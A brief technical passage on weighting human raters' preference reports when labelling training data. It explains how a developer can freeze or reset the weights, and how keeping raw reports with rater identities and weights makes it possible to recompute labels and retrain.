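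While checking the scheme, the developer can freeze the weights or return to equal ones. To undo the effects of bad weights, the developer can recompute the labels under another scheme and retrain the model on them, provided the system has kept every raw report with the rater's identity and the weight at the time. This is harder if the system has stored only the combined preferences.
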